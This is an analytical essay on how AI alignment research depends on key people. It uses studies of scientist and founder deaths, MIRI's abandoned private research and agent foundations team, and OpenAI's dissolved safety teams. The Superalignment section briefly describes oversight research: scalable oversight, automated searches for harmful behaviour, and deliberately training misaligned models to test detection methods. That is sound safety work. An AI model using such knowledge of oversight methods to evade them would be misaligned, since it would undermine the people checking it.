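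Startups suffered large, lasting losses after a founder's death. Small ones often closed, while larger ones survived but sold about 60% less on average. In an earlier version of the analysis, employment fell by about 17%, and firms were about 20 percentage points less likely to be operating two years after the death. Even companies more than eight years old suffered a major setback.

Any change of leadership is disruptive, so the researchers also looked at the deaths of managers who had not founded the company. The death of a founder who managed the firm did more harm, which suggests that founders contribute something successors can't easily supply. An earlier paper, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), reported effects that appeared stronger in industries with more educated workers and more spending on research.

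American startups show a similar pattern. *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a comparison involving 25,000 startups that lost a founder or an early employee. These losses persistently lowered survival, growth and productivity. Losing a founder did the most harm, but losing an early employee also did harm, and small founding teams suffered more than large ones.

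A startup's revenue can depend on the founder's relationships with customers. A small alignment charity has no sales, but it may depend on its founder's relationship with one or two funders, which could leave it just as exposed. The Norwegian figures are a warning for such groups, although the 60% is not a forecast of lost research.

### People who moved

Teams can lose researchers to emigration as well as death. George Borjas and Kirk Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) examined how the emigration of Soviet mathematicians affected those who stayed behind. When the share of specialists who emigrated from an area of mathematics rose by 10 percentage points, the remaining mathematicians published about 7% more papers a year, apparently because they faced less competition. But for those who had worked with very good mathematicians, output fell by about 8% for every 10% of their collaborators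 who left. Borjas and Doran found no consistent effect from losing average collaborators.

This is close to the pattern after a star scientist dies, in which rivals gain and close partners lose. But the emigrants were still alive and doing mathematics, so their case is useful evidence that collaborators can lose out even when the person they worked with is active elsewhere. The dismissed German scientists were also mostly alive, and many found posts abroad, yet their coauthors' productivity still fell.

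Partners who move together may avoid the loss. Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt in *Teams and Bankruptcy*. After the bankruptcies, inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Members of a broken team can therefore recover what they had learned about working together, although their old employer cannot.

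### How the results fit together

Across studies of different places, periods and occupations, how much a person lost depended fairly consistently on how they were connected to the one who left.

| Group affected | Study | Estimated change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthors of star life scientists | *Superstar Extinction* | 5–8% less weighted output | No recovery found |
| Coauthors of dismissed physicists and chemists | Waldinger | 13% and 16.5% lower productivity | Measured up to 1938 |
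| Co-inventors | Jaravel and colleagues | 15% fewer citation-weighted patents | Measured eight years after the death |
| Former collaborators' papers in a star's subfield | *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* | 20.7% fewer | Widened over time |
| Other researchers' papers in that subfield | *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* | 8.6% more | Widened over time |
| Larger startups | Becker and Hvide | About 60% lower sales | Sustained |

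None of the science studies found that a single death stopped a field's work. Subfields kept publishing, and most collaborators remained productive. But a subfield is broader than a research agenda. If newcomers answer the same questions with different methods and without building on the star's papers, the star's agenda may end even though paper counts show that the subfield has recovered.

### Applying the results to alignment

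Alignment leads usually leave by choice, so the effect of losing one is hard to separate from the effect of whatever made the lead resign. The deaths and dismissals help because they show roughly what a loss does when the work was otherwise continuing normally. Losing a scientist or inventor typically caused a gradual, partial decline. If an entire alignment team stops work within weeks of its lead's resignation, the host organization's decisions or members leaving for the same reason as the lead are more likely explanations than the loss of the lead's ideas.

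This inference is weaker for groups whose members can't work independently. In *Superstar Extinction*, 55% of the coauthors had led at least one major government grant, so most had a laboratory, or at least a way to pay for one, after the star died. A junior researcher on a company's safety team has neither. At a five-person charity whose founder raises all the money, work could stop quickly even if the other four were excellent researchers.

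The field is also more exposed because it is young and many of its researchers are new. The evidence on German doctoral students suggests that people at this stage depend more on whoever is training them, so the studies of established coauthors probably understate what newcomers would lose. A departing lead might take several of them along, which would protect them but shrink the old team.

Unlike a sudden death, a chosen departure also allows time to prepare. There is little evidence that preparation helps. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* studied 452 star scientists, about half of whom died after a long illness, and found the same main pattern after those deaths as after sudden ones. But the study doesn't show how many of the ill scientists tried to arrange a handover, and a healthy lead with three months' notice can do much more to train a successor.

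The most important difference is probably that an alignment lead who moves to another company, unlike a scientist who has died, can keep producing ideas and publishing them. The field as a whole may lose almost nothing, or even gain if the new host offers more computing time, but the loss to the old team could still be severe. The Soviet and German cases suggest that collaborators suffer even when the departed person is alive. In those cases political borders separated them from the person who left, while an alignment researcher who changes jobs within San Francisco can still meet former colleagues for lunch. They may be limited in what they can discuss about their work, though, since AI companies compete and keep much of their research confidential.

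The hope that outsiders will fill the gap applies least well to AI alignment. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a subfield that lost its leader could draw on a large pool of trained biologists. Technical AI safety had roughly 600 full-time staff. If one of them takes over a lost leader's agenda, another agenda loses a researcher, just as the newcomers in the life sciences wrote less on their previous subjects.

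Alignment could also recruit from machine learning as a whole, which is far larger. This should work best for agendas that use ordinary machine learning skills, such as interpretability or monitoring models' written reasoning. A programmer or experimentalist can start on those from published papers. Few people could start on the learning-theoretic agenda, which has its own mathematics, without a long apprenticeship.

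Even if many outsiders were available, they might not be interested. In the life sciences, outsiders entered mainly after the death of an especially eminent scientist, whose presence had apparently discouraged them. Vanessa Kosoy and Steve Byrnes seem very unlikely to be deterring many researchers who would otherwise work on their agendas. More plausibly, these agendas are small because few people find them promising or can get paid to pursue them, and removing the lead would change neither. The kind of renewal that the 2019 study found is more likely in a large agenda with a famous leader and an established method.

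Newcomers took about five years to offset the collaborators' decline. That delay may be acceptable in biology, but alignment's active research agendas can be completely replaced in that time, and the AI systems they study change even faster. By the time a replacement arrives, the original question may no longer matter.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to fields that are organized differently. They suggest that the rules for access probably favor insiders where research needs expensive equipment, and that newcomers may meet less resistance where people work alone or in very small groups. They regard research in companies as an open question. Alignment includes all three conditions. A theorist needs little beyond a salary, so almost anyone with the right training could take up an abandoned theoretical problem. An experiment on a company's unreleased model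 requires that company's permission, so outsiders cannot continue it if the company stops.

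## MIRI: research that ended when its senior backers lost confidence

Theoretical research should be fairly easy to continue after the organization running it gives up on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, provides two cases. Nate Soares, who led MIRI until 2023, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its cofounder, were the senior backers of the research in both cases. By the end of 2020 they had lost hope in a set of research directions that MIRI had kept private, and by 2024 they had lost hope in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Both men were still at MIRI, but it withdrew its main effort from the private work and parted with the agent foundations team.

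### The private directions begun in 2017

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. This works well but produces systems that even their developers struggle to understand. In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative that would be as widely applicable and much easier to understand and align. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) traced the new research directions to separate ideas from Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and himself. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

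The researchers built software to test their intuitions, writing much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic. They wanted what Soares called deconfusion, the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity, where a student today can avoid mistakes that the best mathematicians of 1700 made, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. The researchers didn't expect to beat existing methods at tasks like sorting pictures of cats.

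Soares expected this research to depend less on rare people than MIRI's earlier work, which had needed an unusual kind of mathematician whose sense of what was worth pursuing closely matched the team's. The new work could also use good engineers from many backgrounds. Soares wrote, "None of us expect this research to die soon."

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to help few of them. A better understanding of optimization might also help other people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. Researchers had said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and worry about its consequences later.

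Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for. MIRI would also give less help to others working on the same problems. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

By December 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares said in MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This definition of failure is unusual because it describes two people's confidence instead of the result of a test.

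Soares could not decide whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was very hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI had done the work badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was very hard, success might need more time, which MIRI thought the world didn't have. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt. Outsiders could do little to find out which explanation was right, because MIRI had not released the technical details.

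The pace of the work also mattered, because Soares thought alignment researchers had a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and that a project too slow to meet it should be replaced. Some staff left MIRI because the new direction didn't suit their skills. Others moved to different experiments, and a few tried to rescue the 2017 research. Soares was among those who still had some hope for its theory.

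MIRI had strong financial support when it made the decision, so a lack of money doesn't explain it. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it moved staff out of the city during the pandemic. Support was strong enough for MIRI to skip its usual winter fundraiser, and it planned to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million the next year. The poor results came first, followed by the leaders' loss of confidence and the staff changes, and donors kept giving throughout.

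### What the agent foundations team studied

MIRI published the agenda for agent foundations, its older program, in 2014. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Soares as the primary author of most of that agenda. Researchers continued this work alongside the private directions and published much of it.

Embedded agency is the broad problem behind much of the program. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, while simple models of decision-making place the agent outside it, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other.

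Logical induction deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7. A logical inductor treats such probabilities as market prices and keeps revising them. By definition, it must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Soares didn't expect machine learning engineers to use the result, but he valued it because researchers had previously had no theory of how to assign such probabilities, even in principle.

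Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, published in 2020, address the boundary between an agent and everything else. The usual model takes that boundary for granted, along with a fixed channel through which the agent observes and acts. A Cartesian frame instead starts with a set of possible worlds, W, and describes one way of dividing up the situation:

A × E → W

A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of ways the environment could be, and each pairing of an option with an environment produces a world in W. The same set of worlds can have several frames. For example, the agent might be a company in one frame and a single employee in another, with the rest of the company as part of the environment. Researchers can then study how the two agents are related.

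Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for agents whose theories are all incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses and updates on the evidence. This can go badly wrong if the truth isn't on the list, and an agent smaller than its world can't list every possible world in full. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a whole set of probability distributions, M, without deciding how likely each one is. In the simplest version, it values a policy π by its worst expected result:

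V(π) = minimum over μ in M of E[U | π, μ]

U is the agent's measure of success, and the agent picks the policy with the highest V. If one policy scores 10 under one distribution and 0 under another, and a second scores 4 under both, the agent picks the second. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that the framework is relevant when agents modify themselves, deal with other agents or are part of the environment they are learning about.

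In its 2020 update, MIRI reported that the private research had failed and called Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year.

### How the team lost its place

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board, a title that MIRI said better reflected the large influence his views already had on its strategy. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Bourgon gained authority, but Soares and Yudkowsky still had great influence over which research MIRI supported.

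The three also disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget, in addition to what MIRI funded as an organization. This might have protected an unpopular project, because its researchers needed to persuade only one of the three, but it wasn't enough to keep the agent foundations team.

In January 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, explained that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI wasn't shrinking, as it was hiring communications staff and starting a technical governance team. The team had two members and aimed to have five to eight by the end of the year.

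MIRI then announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work as independent researchers. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. It praised the team's "stellar work" and did not say that any particular result had failed.

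MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity manages money for a group without its own legal entity. As an independent group, the team would have relied on donations made specifically for its work, as the forecasting project AI Impacts did. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense."

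Some supporters of the research objected that halting AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, so an organization campaigning for a halt should want this kind of research to continue. A MIRI staff member, who thought the work was worthwhile, replied that the leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

Another supporter drafted an open letter against the decision but changed sides after talking to the researchers. An independent group could raise its own money, control its budget and choose its own questions, which seemed healthier than staying in an organization that had little hope for the team's work. It might also attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics. These were good reasons for the team to leave eventually, but they were less convincing because the team had nowhere to go yet.

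### Where the researchers and ideas went

Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that the discussions leading to the decision to separate, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. He set up a page where readers could pay him monthly, but doubted that it would become his main income.

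Demski kept the same research program. He works mainly on "tiling agents", the problem of determining when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. This is essentially the problem of when one intelligence can trust another that may be smarter and that it can't predict in detail. In spring 2025 he led a project on this with four trainees. According to his *Understanding Trust project update*, two of them became coauthors of a paper he had drafted the year before, and the group kept meeting weekly after the project ended.

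Setting up a shared organization took longer. Supporters founded AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but it got relatively little money. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a joint agenda. Some people involved thought they shouldn't force agreement and should start with an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

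By 2026 AFFINE was training newcomers. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a monthlong seminar for thirty participants in a Bohemian château, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. There were too few good mentors, so the organizers built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to each other. They told participants to work on the hardest theoretical problems without trying to produce anything presentable. The organizers' funding appeal, *AFFINE event prep*, mentions a second seminar in January, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that could help create research organizations. AFFINE was by then useful to the field, though not as the employer the team had needed in 2024.

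Kosoy's infra-Bayesian work continued at other institutions. Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), directs AI research at the nonprofit ALTER and is studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended a general theory of regret to infra-Bayesian agents. Regret measures how much worse a learner does than it could have done. Kosoy's announcement, *New Paper* (2025), reports that the result is closely connected to logical induction, another idea from MIRI's published research, because the learning algorithm in the proof forms its beliefs in a similar way.

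Money remained scarce for some of this work. Kosoy asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund to pay for CORAL's third researcher but raised nothing (*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*). The wider community was also small. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025, *Announcing*) planned for about 35 people at the third Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026.

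The creation of Resolution, a large nonprofit for alignment research, changed the former MIRI researchers' prospects. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. By early September it had an agent foundations team. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the members as Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, who had also worked at MIRI. They planned to work "in the spirit of" the old team, and their first projects included trust between agents, the nature of concepts and better foundations for game theory.

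Resolution can afford to take a long shot because it has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was MIRI's largest donor in 2020. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling the grant its biggest for technical AI safety so far.

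The team still depends on other people's confidence. Research directors at Resolution have substantial freedom to choose their questions and staff, but they all report to Geoffrey Irving, and the organization began with one funder. Resolution expects to find nearer-term uses for ideas from agent foundations in today's language models. Gillen's team wants to develop new theory for understanding minds, and Gillen said that joining was not an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. If the nearer-term uses don't appear, Irving may have less reason than the team to continue the work.

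### What publication made possible

A newcomer could learn agent foundations from published papers and essays and work on its problems without joining MIRI. The private program gave outsiders much less to work with. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described it as thinking about "various kinds of math" and implementing things. Someone persuaded by Soares's 2018 account of the program's goals still could not repeat an experiment from it.

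In that account, Soares compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism. Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Maxwell, however, had been able to read Faraday's work. MIRI gave up on the 2017 directions before anyone had condensed the research in a similar way, and outsiders never received its notes.

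Secrecy may also have made the research worse while it was under way. Soares thought privacy helped people think freely, and in 2018 he expected it to speed up progress. Demski came to believe that secret research is much slower because it gets less feedback. He also found it hard to see how secret work would ever help, since MIRI had only a vague idea of what would happen if someone there discovered something good enough. The slow progress Soares reported in 2020 fits Demski's view, but public research on a very hard problem would also have been slow.

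The programs differed in more than publication. Two of the people who had conceived the private research gave up on it as their main work, whereas several agent foundations researchers still wanted to continue when MIRI stopped paying them. Although newcomers joined them, much of the later work came from the same few people, including Demski, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Appel. The record therefore shows that published research can continue after its host organization drops it, but is weaker evidence that it would continue without the people who wrote it.

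Outsiders might also have ignored the private work if they had seen it. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would find it academically interesting but of no practical interest. Still, publishing it would have let them decide for themselves, and might have helped someone work out which of his three explanations was right.

### Dependence on sponsors, or a justified change of mind

The end of the agent foundations team looks like a clear case of dependence on internal sponsors. Everyone on the team relied on Soares and Yudkowsky for their place at MIRI. A truck factor based on research tasks would have made the team seem fairly safe, because it had several capable researchers. Having two sponsors gave little extra protection because both lost hope for the same reason, which was equivalent to a common-cause departure of sponsors even though nobody had resigned.

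There is also a good case that MIRI changed its mind for sound reasons. It existed to reduce the danger from advanced AI, and had no duty to preserve a research program for its own sake. If its leaders thought that powerful AI would arrive before the theory was ready, they had good reason to spend their time and donors' money on work that seemed more likely to help. A new executive with the same beliefs would probably have made the same decision. On this reading, the program ended because of the evidence about timing, and a more secure sponsor would only have delayed a necessary change.

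Gillen's announcement gives this reading some support. Gillen thinks that agent foundations, like most technical safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that efforts to delay superintelligence are generally more important. MIRI holds a similar view. Gillen still thinks the research is worth continuing, partly because some of the knowledge will be needed if there is enough time.

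The two readings are compatible. The team depended on Soares and Yudkowsky if they could end its support, whether or not they were right about the research and the time available. The evidence for dependence is strong. The researchers wanted to continue, MIRI was hiring for other work, and Resolution later took on much the same research. Resolution's decision doesn't show that MIRI was wrong, because Resolution had far more money and was betting that AI systems, which had become much better at mathematics since 2024, could speed up the theoretical work.

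A loss of confidence in the research itself better explains the end of the private program. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped conceive the program, watched it for three years and been disappointed by the results. They were research leads as well as sponsors, so they had better grounds for judging it than a distant executive would. The program still depended heavily on them, because nobody outside MIRI had enough information to disagree with their judgment.

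A succession plan for Soares or Yudkowsky would not obviously have saved either program, since both men were still at MIRI. The agent foundations team needed another host willing to pay for research with a small chance of success, and finding one took a little over two years.

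## OpenAI: safety teams dissolved after their leaders left

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, leaders of safety teams have often left at about the time their teams closed. This makes it harder to tell which event caused the other than at MIRI, whose senior backers withdrew their support while still in their jobs. OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and early 2026. In summer 2026, it placed its other safety teams under a research executive and divided one team's work by subject, although it denies disbanding that team.

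### Superalignment and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of Leike's earlier team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

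OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set out a plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team first needed a way to train such a system on tasks that people can't easily judge, partly by having other AI systems help judge them, a form of scalable oversight. The researchers would then automatically search the trained system for harmful behavior and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

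A plan like this needs a lot of compute. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," and Leike wrote on Twitter that this was not a small amount.

The Superalignment team never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a Fortune investigation that drew on about six people familiar with the team's work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said the team got a far smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The team still published some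 research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year. The company might have owed the team 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or only 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. By May 2024, after ten months, the team should have had about 17 units on the first reading, 4 on the second and 1 or 2 on the third.

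Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20%, but that clearly breaks the promise only under the first interpretation. The refused requests are better evidence of weak support because, whatever OpenAI meant by 20%, the team asked for chips and OpenAI's managers chose to use them for something else.

The promise was also a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023, so it would have become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. If capacity had reached 500 units, a full 20 units a year would have been only 4% of it.

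### How Superalignment ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever then stepped down from the board.

Some outlets reported that Sutskever continued to lead Superalignment remotely. Kahn's sources denied this, saying that he never came back to work, had no access to the team's research and played no role in directing it. They also regarded him as the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. By their account, the team lost him as both research lead and internal sponsor about six months before he formally resigned.

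Sutskever and Leike formally left within days of each other in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial." Leike was much more critical, writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time "until we reached a breaking point." *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the remark the day he posted it. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

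OpenAI gave responsibility for its alignment research to another cofounder, John Schulman. He held the role for only about three months. He left for Anthropic in August, as the newsletter Obsolete later recounted.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by late August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight who had left, including Schulman. Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up." His figures are one critic's estimate and cover more than the Superalignment team, but a loss on this scale would have left few experienced people to rebuild that team.

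### Whether the exits caused the collapse

The order of events suggests that Superalignment had lost much of its support before its leaders resigned. Managers were refusing its requests months earlier, and the shortage of computing power was one of the complaints that led Leike to leave.

Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five said that access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said that the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the team probably suffered because Sutskever, its sponsor, had fallen out with Altman, and the decisive loss in this case of key-person dependence came in November, not May. If the other source is right, Sutskever hadn't been able to get the team enough computing power even when he was most influential, and keeping him would have helped less. Both accounts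 may be partly true, since the team could have been short from the start and then had even less access later.

The quarterly allocations would settle this, but the public has only the accounts of anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Most of them support Leike's account. People close to a team are likely to know that managers refused its requests, but they are less likely to know why, and they may not have known how many other teams were also refused.

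If Leike had stayed, the team might well have survived the summer, because OpenAI would have found it awkward to close a team it had called vital while its leader was still there. But the team probably still wouldn't have gotten the chips for its larger experiments. Leike had already led it without Sutskever for six months, and OpenAI had kept refusing its requests for them.

OpenAI also could have kept the team open when he left. About 25 researchers remained, and Schulman, a senior scientist, was available to lead them. The studies of sudden deaths found that scientists who lost a leading collaborator usually declined gradually, whereas Superalignment closed within days because the company chose to close it. The resignations gave OpenAI an occasion to do so, but the loss of support better explains the decision.

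Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave some idea of the reasons in their reply to Leike. They put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on working out theoretical methods for future models, which Superalignment existed to prepare for. Neither man said Superalignment's research had failed, so poor results are a weak explanation here, unlike in the case of DeepMind's sparse autoencoders.

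The closure alone doesn't support the broader conclusion in Salib's (2024) title, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. OpenAI still had people working on the safety of its current models, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar projects on other teams. But the closure does show that within a year OpenAI had stopped treating a separate, long-range program as one of its main commitments.

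The case also shows that a second leader may give little protection. Having two leads helped for a while, because Leike could direct the research when Sutskever stopped. But Leike couldn't replace Sutskever's influence, and both exits probably came from the same breakdown of trust between Altman and the people most worried about safety. This would make them a common-cause departure. The evidence is stronger for Leike, who explained his reasons, than for Sutskever, whose farewell contained no complaint. A third leader with similar views would have faced the same refusals and had the same reasons to leave.

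Schulman, who also left that summer, said publicly that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and return to technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. People have reasons to be polite about a former employer, but his statement suggests that not every resignation was a protest.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's later reorganizations differed in when the leaders left and where the teams' work went, though they look alike in a list of departures.

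| Team | Leader | What happened to the leader | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Resigned in October 2024 | OpenAI spread its staff among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Became chief futurist in early 2026, then left in July | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Left in July 2026 | Work continued under an interim head, who reported to a research executive |
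| Preparedness | At least two in turn | Moved to other work | OpenAI divided its work by subject but denies disbanding it |

AGI Readiness advised the company on whether it, and the world, could handle much more capable AI. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years. In a farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete published in full, he said that the team's economic researchers would join the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the others would move to various teams. He also said he was arranging for Achiam's new Mission Alignment team to take over some of the projects.

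This ending was much more orderly than Superalignment's, and Brundage did not complain that OpenAI had given his team too few resources. He said that the company's restrictions on what he could publish had become too much for him, and that he could have more effect as an independent policy researcher. He also felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his new work. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this.

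It is more plausible that Brundage's departure ended his team than that Leike's ended Superalignment. Brundage was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and an advisory team depends on executives listening to it. But he announced his resignation and the team's breakup together, so his message doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept the team if he had stayed.

Besides his research, Brundage raised concerns, and some colleagues told him they were sad to lose someone so willing to do it. He replied that people usually overestimate the downsides of speaking up, and that they all had an obligation to do it. If a group relies on one respected person to ask the awkward questions, those questions may go unasked after that person leaves, even though everyone is allowed to ask them.

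Few of his early collaborators were there to take over that role. The newsletter Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. As Obsolete acknowledged, turnover is normal at a startup over five years, and these papers aren't a random sample of the company. Still, the count suggests that OpenAI retained little institutional memory from that period.

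Mission Alignment is the clearest case of a team that closed without losing its leader first. Altman announced in September 2024 that Achiam would lead the team, which was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and that Achiam had stayed at OpenAI with the new title of chief futurist.

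Gizmodo dated the closure to February 2026 and suggested that Mission Alignment had been the successor to Superalignment. Despite their similar names, Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, while Superalignment did technical research. The closure is therefore little evidence of what happened to Superalignment's research agenda. It is more relevant to Brundage's handover, because OpenAI closed the team that was to receive some of his projects about 16 months after he left.

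### Safety Systems and Preparedness

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His group worked on model behavior and tested models for dangerous abilities. He left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

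When Heidecke, the head of safety, left, OpenAI named a successor at once and kept the work going. The main change was that the head of safety now reported to someone who was also responsible for research. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made safety report to a research leader. Stan writes in one sentence that Heidecke's exit followed the restructuring and in another that the restructuring followed his exit, so it is unclear whether he left because of the restructuring or OpenAI took his departure as a chance to restructure.

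The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the risk. It had already changed leaders more than once. OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry, its first head, from that role in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left management to join a team working on uses of AI in healthcare.

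OpenAI's spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that Sandhini Agarwal chaired. Preparedness continued through at least two changes of leader. The written rules and the committee may have helped, since a new leader could apply existing rules, but OpenAI would probably have continued the assessments anyway if it still wanted them.

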